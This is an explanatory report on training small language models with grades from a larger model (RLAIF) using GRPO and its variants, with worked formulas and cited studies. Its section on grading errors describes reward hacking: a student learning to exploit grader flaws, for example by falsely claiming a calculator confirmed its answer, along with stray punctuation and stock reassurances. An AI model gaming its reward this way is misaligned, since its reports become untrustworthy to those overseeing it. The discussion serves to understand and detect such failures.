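# Training a Language Model on a Larger Model's Grades: Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback with GRPO

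## Background: how a larger model grades a smaller one

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on another model's judgements instead of people's. In one common version, a smaller model, the student, answers questions, and a larger model, the grader, scores each answer and often the reasoning that led to it. An algorithm then adjusts the student to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the student answer each question several times, often eight, and compares the scores within that group.

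The method suits tasks where no program can check an answer, such as medical advice or summaries, and tasks where a correct answer can take many forms. Its weakness is that the student learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is wrong.

### Training by reward

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. Developers first set the parameters by pretraining the model to predict a very large body of text. They usually then train it to predict example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

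Unlike both of those stages, training by reward needs no text to copy, only a score. The model writes its own response, an outside process gives that response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable.

For most of what people ask a chatbot, no formula yields that number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets it from people indirectly. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to tens of thousands of these choices. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the difference between two scores predicts which response people would choose:

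$$P(\text{first preferred to second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred to it. Once built, the reward model can score as many responses as training requires. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the token probabilities of the model being trained move away from those of its starting version, which discourages the model from producing odd text that happens to score well.

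### From human preferences to model preferences

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. In *Constitutional AI*, they kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with 16 short principles. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

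For each pair of responses, a language model received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the two responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so a pair could count as 70–30 instead of an outright win. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better behaviour by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. They trained a single reward model on 182,831 comparisons for harm, labelled by the model, and 135,296 for helpfulness, labelled by humans. The rest of the training followed RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants, the largest with 52 billion parameters, as less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained with human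 labels for harm. The harm labels came from a model in the same series, so this first RLAIF experiment did not depend on a larger grader.

Because the reward model mixed human and model labels, the experiment could not show whether model labels alone are as good as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared the two. The student was the Extra-Small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, and the Large version supplied the preferences. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF student's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, and the RLHF student's 73% of the time, over those of a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning. When evaluators compared the two students with each other, they preferred each equally often. In dialogue, they judged 88% of the RLAIF student's responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. The researchers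 estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

Length explains part of the gain on summaries. Both trained students wrote longer summaries than the baseline did, and their win rates fell to 59% and 61% after a statistical correction for length. Model and human feedback were still tied after the correction.

The same study also compared graders of different sizes. PaLM 2 Large agreed with human preferences on 78.0% of summary pairs, Small on 73.8% and Extra-Small on 62.7%. Human annotators agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such pairs. Extra-Small's choices depended heavily on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped the two, it chose the same position again 56% of the time, compared with 18% for Large. Yet when Extra-Small supplied the preferences for a student of its own size, evaluators still preferred that student to the baseline in 68%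 of cases. A grader with a high error rate can therefore improve a student, at least over a training run of this length and on a task where grading errors do this little harm.

### A separate reward model, or grades straight from the grader

Both studies trained a reward model on the grader's preferences, then used it to score the student's responses. This saves compute because the large model labels a fixed set of pairs once and a small model does the scoring during training. But the reward model learns from responses the student generated before its own training began. As the student changes, its responses resemble those examples less, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

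To solve this, they dropped the reward model and had the grader score every response during training. In this test the grader was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the student. Evaluators preferred the directly graded student to the supervised baseline in 74% of cases, and to the student trained with a reward model in 60%. Direct grading has since become the usual way to train with GRPO on a model's judgements, and the rest of this report covers it.

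### One cycle of direct grading

Here is a question from school arithmetic. A shop takes 25% off an $80 coat and then adds 10% tax. What does the buyer pay?

1. The student writes its reasoning and an answer. It might write that a quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60, that a tenth of 60 is 6, and that the buyer pays sixty-six dollars. It answers the same question seven more times, with random variation in the choice of tokens, and some of those attempts go wrong.
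2. Software places each response in a prompt for the grader, together with the question and instructions for grading. Depending on the design, the prompt also holds a reference answer ("$66"), a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or neither. Designers also choose whether the grader sees the reasoning or only the final answer, a choice with large consequences for what the student learns to write.
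3. The grader writes a verdict, sometimes after a critique or a longer chain of reasoning.
4. Software extracts the verdict and converts it into a number, the grade.
5. GRPO compares the eight grades and adjusts the student toward the responses that scored above the group's average.

Grading is easier when the prompt includes a reference answer, because the grader then needs only to check whether two expressions mean the same thing. Lee, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models*, used this kind of grading to train students that answer questions about images. The grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, has 32 billion parameters, and the students had between 1 and 8 billion. The grader reads the question, the correct answer and the student's text, then writes a brief explanation followed by a 1 or a 0. A simple text-matching program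 would have needed far less compute, but it would mark "twenty percent" wrong when the reference answer is "20".

With a rubric, the grader has to decide whether a response meets each criterion, which takes more judgement. With neither aid, it relies entirely on what it learned in training. A grader that cannot solve the coat problem may then approve a wrong solution that reads well.

The fourth step can also fail, because graders sometimes produce text that software can't extract a verdict from. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained graders to reason before scoring and found that they repeated themselves endlessly or broke the required format in 5% to 10% of cases. Further training brought the rate below 1%.

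### Turning a verdict into a number

The simplest grade is a yes or no, recorded as 1 or 0. It works well for questions with one right answer, but for an essay it discards most of what the grader could report, since a passable essay and an excellent one both get a 1.

A scale keeps more. Liu and colleagues had their graders give each response a whole number from 0 to 9. Whole numbers still produce many ties, and two responses with the same grade give GRPO no reason to prefer either. So the researchers did not use the number the grader wrote. They looked at the probability the grader gave to every possible score at that point and computed the average:

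$$s=\sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Suppose the grader gives one response a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The expected score is 7.1. For a second response, the chances are 10%, 50% and 40%, so the expected score is 7.3. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected score ranks the second response higher. The PaLM 2 experiment with direct grading used the same calculation on a scale from 1 to 10, then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. The method requires access to the grader's token probabilities, which a company that sells a model over the internet may not provide.

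Rubrics break the judgement into parts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as a later stage of AI feedback, which began with preferences between pairs and then spread to training in areas without checkable answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the usual formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The grade is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total of the positive weights:

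$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[\text{criterion } k \text{ met}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

Suppose the question is why ice floats, and the student answers that ice is less dense than water, that lakes therefore freeze from the top, and that the low density comes from air trapped in the ice. The first two statements are true, but the third is wrong. Water expands when it freezes because its molecules settle into a more open structure.

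| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains the open structure of frozen water | 3 | No | 0 |
| Gives a consequence in nature | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Blames trapped air for the low density | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The contributions add up to 3 and the positive weights to 10, so the grade is 0.3. If the grader misses the sentence about trapped air, the grade rises to 0.7. A response that met only the first two criteria would get 0.8, and one that contained only the sentence about trapped air would get −0.4.

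Rubric grading can be set up in several ways. The grader can return true or false for each criterion, or a rating from 0 to 10. It can write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. It can assess the criteria one at a time or all in one pass. Zhang and colleagues tested these variants with graders of 3 and 20 billion parameters and students of 1.5 and 1.7 billion. The variants differed in how accurate the grades were and how good the trained students were.

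The last method again uses comparisons. The grader sees two responses from the same group and picks the better one, and a response's grade is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, a response that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The average win rate is always one half, even if every response in the group is terrible. This matters little for GRPO, which compares responses only within a group, but a developer can no longer tell from the average grade whether the student is improving.

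### What grading costs

Comparing responses in pairs takes many more calls to the grader than scoring each one separately. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and a careful designer presents each pair in both orders to cancel the grader's position bias, which makes 56 calls for one question. Scoring takes eight. Liu and colleagues used scores instead of comparisons in most of their experiments for this reason. Rubrics also add calls if the grader assesses one criterion at a time, since four criteria and eight responses take 32 calls per question.

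The compute needed for a single call depends mostly on how much the grader writes. A grader that outputs only a score has to read the response and produce one token, while a grader that reasons first may write more than the student did. Liu and colleagues allowed their students up to 2,048 tokens per response and their graders up to 4,096. They trained students of 4 to 8 billion parameters on four machines with eight Nvidia A100 processors each, and they needed four more to run the reasoning graders, which had at most 8 billion parameters. A run of 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, and grading occupied 32 processors for that time, as many as the training itself. A grader several times larger than the student would take the larger share of the hardware.

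### Why grade at all, when the student could imitate?

A developer with access to a larger model could have it write the answers and train the student to reproduce them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that this simpler method had been underrated. At the time, developers typically fine-tuned a student on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then applied feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback often raised the student's win rate on a test of following instructions by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers fine-tuned the same students, including Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4's answers instead. Those students matched or beat the ones that had received GPT-4's feedback, and adding feedback after this training improved them little or not at all. Most of the apparent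 benefit of feedback came from using a weaker model to write the answers than to judge them.

The result is more striking because the test favoured feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, gave the feedback during training and judged the students afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues used a toy problem to explain why copying a larger model can help a student more than learning from its feedback. The problem has 100 possible actions ranked by quality. The larger model's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Feedback can only pick out the better of the actions the student tries, and the student rarely tries a very good one. Copying the larger model puts the student near the 80th percentile at once. The researchers also noted that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a model must read both answers before comparing them, which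 can take more computation than writing one.

These results do not apply directly to GRPO. The experiments used a method that learns from a fixed set of pairs collected before training, so the student never got feedback on its improved responses. With GRPO, the student writes new responses throughout training, so the grader can reward better attempts as the student improves. Sharma and colleagues expected feedback to do better when some of the student's own attempts surpass the larger model's typical answer.

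Imitation has its own difficulty. The student learns from texts the larger model wrote, and once it makes a mistake the larger model would not have made, it has no examples of how to recover. A newer technique, on-policy distillation, deals with this by having the student write the response and the larger model, here called the teacher, assign a probability to each token of it. The reward for a token is

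$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})-\log p_{\text{student}}(\text{token})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher would have given it 0.5, the reward is +1.6. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.0. A thousand-token response therefore yields a thousand signals, whereas a grader gives one for the whole response.

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces figures from Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models. A student that began at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, reached 67.6% after 17,920 processor-hours of reinforcement learning. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 processor-hours. The comparison is with reinforcement learning in general,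 not specifically with the case where a larger model supplies the grades. Still, it is a strong reason to consider distillation before using a suitable teacher only as a grader.

Many models are unsuitable as teachers. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), like most work on the technique, assumes that the student and teacher divide text into the same tokens and that the developer can obtain the teacher's probabilities. A grader only needs to read and write text, so any model can serve as one, including a competitor's model accessed through a paid API.

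Even a compatible teacher can make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already improved through reinforcement learning and gave it a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. Although the teacher scored slightly higher than the student on mathematics, training pushed the student back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning, as did training with a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities adopts the teacher's habits, whether or not they are better than its own. Some of those habits are superficial. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) found that differences in wording and formatting carry large weight in the training signal even where student and teacher express the same mathematical idea.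 A grader that checks the final answer, by contrast, gives full marks to a correct solution even if the larger model would never have written it.

Imitation also offers little to a developer whose student is already the best model available. The companies that train the largest models have no larger grader, but they can use a model of equal size, an earlier one, or a copy of the student itself. Lee and colleagues at Google trained a student for helpful dialogue with its own starting version as the grader, and evaluators preferred the trained student to the starting version in 66% of cases. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, likewise graded students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with frozen copies of themselves, on the premise that language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Sharma and colleagues had started from the opposite premise, that models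 often generate better than they judge, and both groups cite earlier research in support. Which of the two a model does better probably depends on the task and on the information the grader has. A reference answer or a detailed rubric gives even a copy of the student information that the student lacked. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI supervision can keep working only if the supervisor's abilities grow in proportion to those of the model it supervises, and if the supervisor itself holds to the intended goals.

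### Errors in the grades

The true reward is the score a response would get if someone graded it exactly as the designer intended. Nobody observes it directly during training, and the student receives only the grade. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, calls the difference between the true reward and the grade the "proxy gap".

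When the only possible grades are right and wrong, the gap takes two forms. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts. In the coat problem, this would happen if a student reasoned that 25% off and 10% on make 15% off, and the grader accepted its answer of $68. A false negative is a right response that the grader rejects, for instance "sixty-six dollars" because the reference answer has digits. A student that adds the tax before taking the discount also gets $66, and whether this earns full marks depends on whether the designer cares about following the steps in the question.

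Errors also differ in their cause, which can matter more for training than their frequency. A random error depends only on whether the response is right. A grader that reversed one verdict in twenty, regardless of what the student had written, would make only random errors. A systematic error is tied to some other feature of the response or to a feature of the question. The grader that rejects every answer written in words makes systematic errors, and a student trained on its grades will learn to write digits, which is a harmless habit.

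An exploitable error is a systematic false positive triggered by something the student writes often enough for training to reinforce. For example, a grader might accept any solution that ends by claiming a calculator confirmed the result. This flaw has no effect on training if the student never makes that claim, but if 2% of its responses do, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one. On hard questions, where most of the other seven responses are wrong and the grader rejects them, the response with the false claim gets the top grade in its group. Training then makes the claim more common, so it appears in more groups and is rewarded more often. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on what the student tends to write as well as on the grader, and it can change during training.

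Reward hacking occurs when the student's grades rise through the grader's errors while the true reward stalls or falls. Some researchers use the term only when the true reward falls. Mild forms appeared in the earliest RLAIF work. Bai and colleagues found that students trained for too long became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances to most of their replies. The Google students tended to end their summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and deleted these characters before human evaluators saw the summaries.

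Grades also rise when the student is really improving, so rising grades alone are not enough to identify the problem. To tell the two cases apart, researchers score the student's responses again with an audit grader that plays no part in the reward, which can be a stronger model, a panel of models or an exact check. An audit grader that is a language model can make the same errors as the training grader, and then both sets of scores rise while the responses get no better.

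## How GRPO turns grades into changes in the student

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with grades from a reward model they had built on a 7-billion-parameter base model. The student's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The algorithm became widely known a year later through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which a program checked the answers and the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Gupta and Joshi write in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) that this kind of training now underpins most open reasoning models. GRPO needs only a number for each response, so its steps are the same whether a program or a larger model supplies it.

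### What GRPO replaced

Training should discourage a response graded 7 if the student usually gets an 8 on that question, but encourage it if the student usually gets a 3. Algorithms therefore compare each grade with a baseline, an estimate of what the student would normally get. The difference is called the advantage.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward after every token, based on the question and the response so far. If the prediction climbs from 3 to 6 over a sentence, the tokens in that sentence get a positive advantage. PPO can therefore, in principle, credit the good parts of a response and penalise the bad ones.

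*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for avoiding the value model. It is typically about as large as the student and has to be trained alongside it, which takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it must make an accurate prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

GRPO keeps most of PPO but uses the average grade of a group of responses as the baseline. The developer no longer trains a second network, but the student has to generate more responses and the grader has to grade them. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question, and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16.

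### From grades to advantages

Take the question of why ice floats. The student answers it eight times, and the grader gives each response a whole number from 0 to 9. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each grade and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the grades spread:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the grade of response $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's grades.

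| Response | Grade | Grade minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 1.41 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 1.41 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0.94 |
| D | 3 | −1 | −0.47 |
| E | 3 | −1 | −0.47 |
| F | 2 | −2 | −0.94 |
| G | 2 | −2 | −0.94 |
| H | 2 | −2 | −0.94 |

The grades add up to 32, so the mean is 4. The squared differences from the mean add up to 36. Dividing by eight gives 4.5, so the standard deviation is its square root, 2.12. Some software divides by seven instead of eight, which makes every advantage about 6% smaller. Because the mean and standard deviation depend on all eight grades, one wrong grade changes the advantage of every response in the group.

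### The full objective

GRPO adjusts the student's parameters, written $\theta$, in small steps that raise the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

The outer sum runs over the $G$ responses in the group, and the inner sum runs over the $L_i$ tokens in response $i$.

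The **probability ratio** $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the student now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. Suppose response A contains the word "expands", to which the student had given a probability of 0.10. Before any update the ratio is 1, and the word contributes 1.41 to the inner sum. If the probability rises to 0.11, the ratio is 1.1 and the contribution is 1.55. Raising the probability raises the objective, so training adjusts the parameters to raise it. For a word in response F, the same rise would take the contribution from −0.94 to −1.03, so training lowers the word's probability instead. All tokens share the same parameters, so each update has to balance thousands of these adjustments.

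Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can change a token's probability. If the developer makes several updates from the same batch, the student becomes less like the version that wrote the responses, and their grades become a poorer guide. With the common setting $\varepsilon=0.2$, the word "expands" stops contributing to the update once its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The word in response F, if it also started at 0.10, stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.08.

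The minimum in the formula does not limit the ratio when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely. If such a token in response F has become five times as likely as it was, it contributes −4.7 rather than the clipped −1.13, so training can still lower its probability. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) traces collapses in training to this case, because very large ratios produced very large updates. It adds a second upper bound on the ratio, well above $1+\varepsilon$.

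If the developer makes only one update per batch, as the DeepSeekMath team did, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. The DeepSeek-R1 team divided each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 parts and updated the student after each part. They set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which allows a token to become 11 times as likely. They found that lower values stopped the student from learning from many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

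**The KL penalty.** $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the student has moved from a fixed reference model, usually its own starting version:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the student give to the token. The penalty $D$ is zero when they agree. If the reference model gives a token 0.10 and the student gives it 0.20, $D$ is 0.19. DeepSeekMath set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04, so the weighted penalty for this token would be 0.008, which is very small compared with an advantage of 1.41. For a token whose probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.9, the weighted penalty would be 0.23. DeepSeek-R1 used a much weaker penalty, with $\beta=0.001$, and replaced the reference model with the latest student every 400 steps. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from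 the reward, but GRPO puts it directly in the objective, so the advantages depend only on the grades.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty matters when a reward model does the grading, because it keeps the student near the kind of text on which that model is accurate. A program that checks answers does not have this limit, so developers who use one can drop the penalty and save the memory the reference model uses. The argument for dropping it does not cover a larger model acting as grader, which may also misjudge unfamiliar text. Liu and colleagues nevertheless left the penalty out when they trained students on a model's scores, because it had not improved the results.

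**Division by length.** The factor $1/L_i$ gives every response the same total weight, however long it is. If response A has 100 tokens and response B has 400, and both have an advantage of 1.41, each token of A gets a weight of 0.014 and each token of B gets 0.0035. If two poor responses, F and H, have 100 and 500 tokens, each token of F gets −0.0094 and each token of H gets −0.0019, so the longer response is discouraged only a fifth as strongly per token.

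### One advantage for the whole response

Every token in a response has the same advantage $A_i$, so every token of response A gets 1.41. If A correctly explains that water molecules form an open structure when they freeze, then adds that trapped air also makes ice light, training makes both statements more likely. If response D begins with the true statement that ice is less dense than water before it goes wrong, training makes that statement less likely, along with the rest of D.

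Repetition corrects some of this. Ignoring the answers' lengths, if the claim about trapped air appears in A, F and G, its advantages add up to 1.41 − 0.94 − 0.94 = −0.47, and training discourages it overall. If it appears only in A and F, the total is +0.47 and training encourages it. Over many groups, a step that lowers the grade tends to receive more negative advantages than positive ones. A step that doesn't affect the grade, for instance because the grader overlooks it, becomes more or less common depending on which other steps it tends to appear with.

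*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. The algorithm normalises all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.8, the tokens in those steps get advantages of 1.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The faulty middle step still gets a positive advantage because a good step follows it. Scoring steps assigns credit more precisely than scoring whole responses, but it does not fully separate good steps from bad ones.

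### Groups that teach nothing

If the grader gives all eight responses the same grade, whether a 4 or a perfect score, every difference from the mean is zero and so is every advantage. (Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The group then has no effect on the student, apart from any KL penalty.

Uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same grade, are common with right-or-wrong grades. If the student has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, the chance that a group of $G$ answers is uniform is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, that is less than 1% for a question the student gets right half the time, 43% for one it gets right 90% of the time, and 66% at 95%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and found that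 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. They also found that a group of eight yields, on average, 93% of the update from a very large group when the question has a 50% success rate, but only 54% when it has a 5% success rate.

A finer grading scale makes exact ties rare, but GRPO can then magnify tiny differences between grades. Suppose the grader reports expected scores and gives the eight responses 4.03, 4.03, 4.02, 3.99, 3.99, 3.98, 3.98 and 3.98. The differences and the standard deviation are both a hundredth of those in the table, so the advantages are exactly the same. GRPO therefore trains the student just as strongly on differences that may be only noise in the grader's probabilities.

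Normalisation can also give a poor response a positive advantage if its grade is above the group's average. If the grades are five 2s and three 1s, each 2 gets an advantage of 0.77. The report on Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes the same problem, and the model's developers adjusted the group's rewards in response.

### The main variants

Three widely used variants change how GRPO computes the advantages, how it averages over tokens, or which groups it uses.

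| Algorithm | Advantage | Averaging over tokens | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Grade minus mean, divided by standard deviation | Within each response, then across responses | None |
| Dr. GRPO | Grade minus mean | Same fixed divisor for every response | No KL penalty |
| DAPO | As in GRPO | Across all tokens in the group | Separate clipping bounds; no uniform groups; no KL penalty |
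| GDPO | Each reward normalised separately, then added and rescaled across the batch | As in GRPO | None |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduces **Dr. GRPO**, short for "GRPO done right", which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In the ice example, the advantages become 3, 3, 2, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2, and every token of F and H gets the same weight. The group with nearly identical grades gets advantages of at most 0.03, so it has almost no influence on the update.

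Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by response length because it reduces the penalty per token on long wrong responses. The researchers compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics, with a program checking the answers. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the grades had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong responses much shorter than they were under GRPO.

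The argument over the standard deviation is less settled. With right-or-wrong grades, a lone right response in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each right response in an evenly split group gets 1. The researchers call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions that the student almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick worked out that the size of the whole group's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO, and to its square under Dr. GRPO. These values are 0.33 and 0.11 for a group with one right response, and 0.50 and 0.25 for an evenly split group. Evenly split groups therefore have the most influence under both algorithms, but by a smaller ratio under GRPO.

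Extra weight on hard questions can help. In a simulation with 6,000 simplified problems, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. A developer who trusts the grades may therefore want the extra weight. The choice is harder with a fallible grader, since a lone high grade on a hard question may be an error.

**DAPO** (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) comes from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* (2025) found that ordinary clipping limits how much unlikely tokens can gain. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The student then repeats the phrasings it already favours, and its responses become nearly identical. DAPO therefore raises the upper clipping bound to $1+0.28$ and keeps the lower one at $1-0.2$.

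DAPO also throws out groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, and it keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. It averages the loss over all the tokens in the group, instead of within each response, so that long runs of gibberish don't receive only a small penalty. In tests on a 32-billion-parameter student, with a program checking the answers, ordinary GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024 and the full method reached 50%. Replacing uniform groups was the last change added and raised the score from 42% to 50%, although its effect might have been different without the earlier changes.

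Discarding groups wastes more computation when a large model does the grading, because it must grade every response in a group before we can tell whether the grades are all the same. If they are the same in 44% of groups, the grader must score about 1.8 groups for every one that the student learns from.

**GDPO** (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) is for training with several rewards at once. If a grader scores accuracy and clarity separately, a total of 7 could be 6 + 1 or 4 + 3. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, which hides such differences.

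GRPO can give the same advantages to groups whose total rewards differ. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. In one group, the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first again earns neither but the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, using the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the results, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It then normalises over the whole batch to keep the advantages from growing as the number of rewards increases.

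The Nvidia-led team tested GDPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter student to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for correct format. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both. When the team only dropped the standard deviation from GRPO, as Dr. GRPO does, the student learned to make correct calls but did not reliably learn the format.

Researchers using GDPO still have to decide which reward matters most. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that students often pursue the easiest reward even if it has a low weight. One remedy is to grant the easy reward only when the response also meets a threshold on the harder one. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, had a related problem when using GDPO to train a 14-billion-parameter grader with four rewards. The model had mastered the required format after about 50 steps. Nearly every response then got the same format reward,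 which taught the model nothing, so they shifted weight to the rewards on which it was still behind.

### What current training recipes use

Open training recipes from late 2025 and 2026 mostly combine parts of these variants. *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows Dr. GRPO in not dividing by the standard deviation. It also adopts DAPO's higher upper clipping bound, filtering of uniform groups and averaging over tokens. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, also drops the standard deviation and raises the upper bound. Its developers left out the KL penalty because the student and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of their two Nvidia H100 processors. DeepSeek itself stopped dividing by the standard deviation in DeepSeek-V3.2, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues.

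Other recipes keep the division by the standard deviation. *DyJR* (2026) combines it with DAPO's clipping bounds and averaging over tokens. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) also averages over tokens but keeps the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the original objective with only the KL penalty removed. Liu and colleagues, whose students learned from a model's scores, kept both of the original divisions.

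Other papers have used GDPO for tasks with several rewards. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information. *APE* (2026) trains a model to improve prompts for image generators. It uses GRPO when there is a single reward and GDPO when a vision-language model scores an image on several criteria.

Two papers that report using "GRPO" may therefore differ in how they treat long responses, hard questions and small differences between grades. Each of these differences in treatment can change how a grading error affects the student.

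### Grades from pairwise comparisons

GRPO can also use a response's win rate against the others in its group as the grade. This changes the advantages but leaves the rest of the algorithm the same.

Suppose the grader's comparisons agree with the grades in the ice example, and a tie counts as half a win. Responses A and B each beat six others and tie with one, for a win rate of 6.5/7, or 0.93. C wins 0.71 of its comparisons, D and E win 0.50, and F, G and H win 0.14. The advantages become 1.36 for A and B, 0.68 for C, 0 for D and E, and −1.13 for F, G and H. C's advantage was 0.94 when calculated from the grades, where C was only one point below the best and three points above D. It is lower here because win rates depend only on the order of the responses, not on how far apart their grades are.

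If the grader must always choose a winner, and its choices are consistent, the eight win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The best response then gets an advantage of 1.53 whether the responses are excellent, terrible or almost identical. The win rates are never all equal, but some of what the student learns will come from arbitrary choices between equally good responses. Nvidia's 235-billion-parameter grader for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) loses less information because it reads two responses together and gives each its own helpfulness score as well as ranking them.

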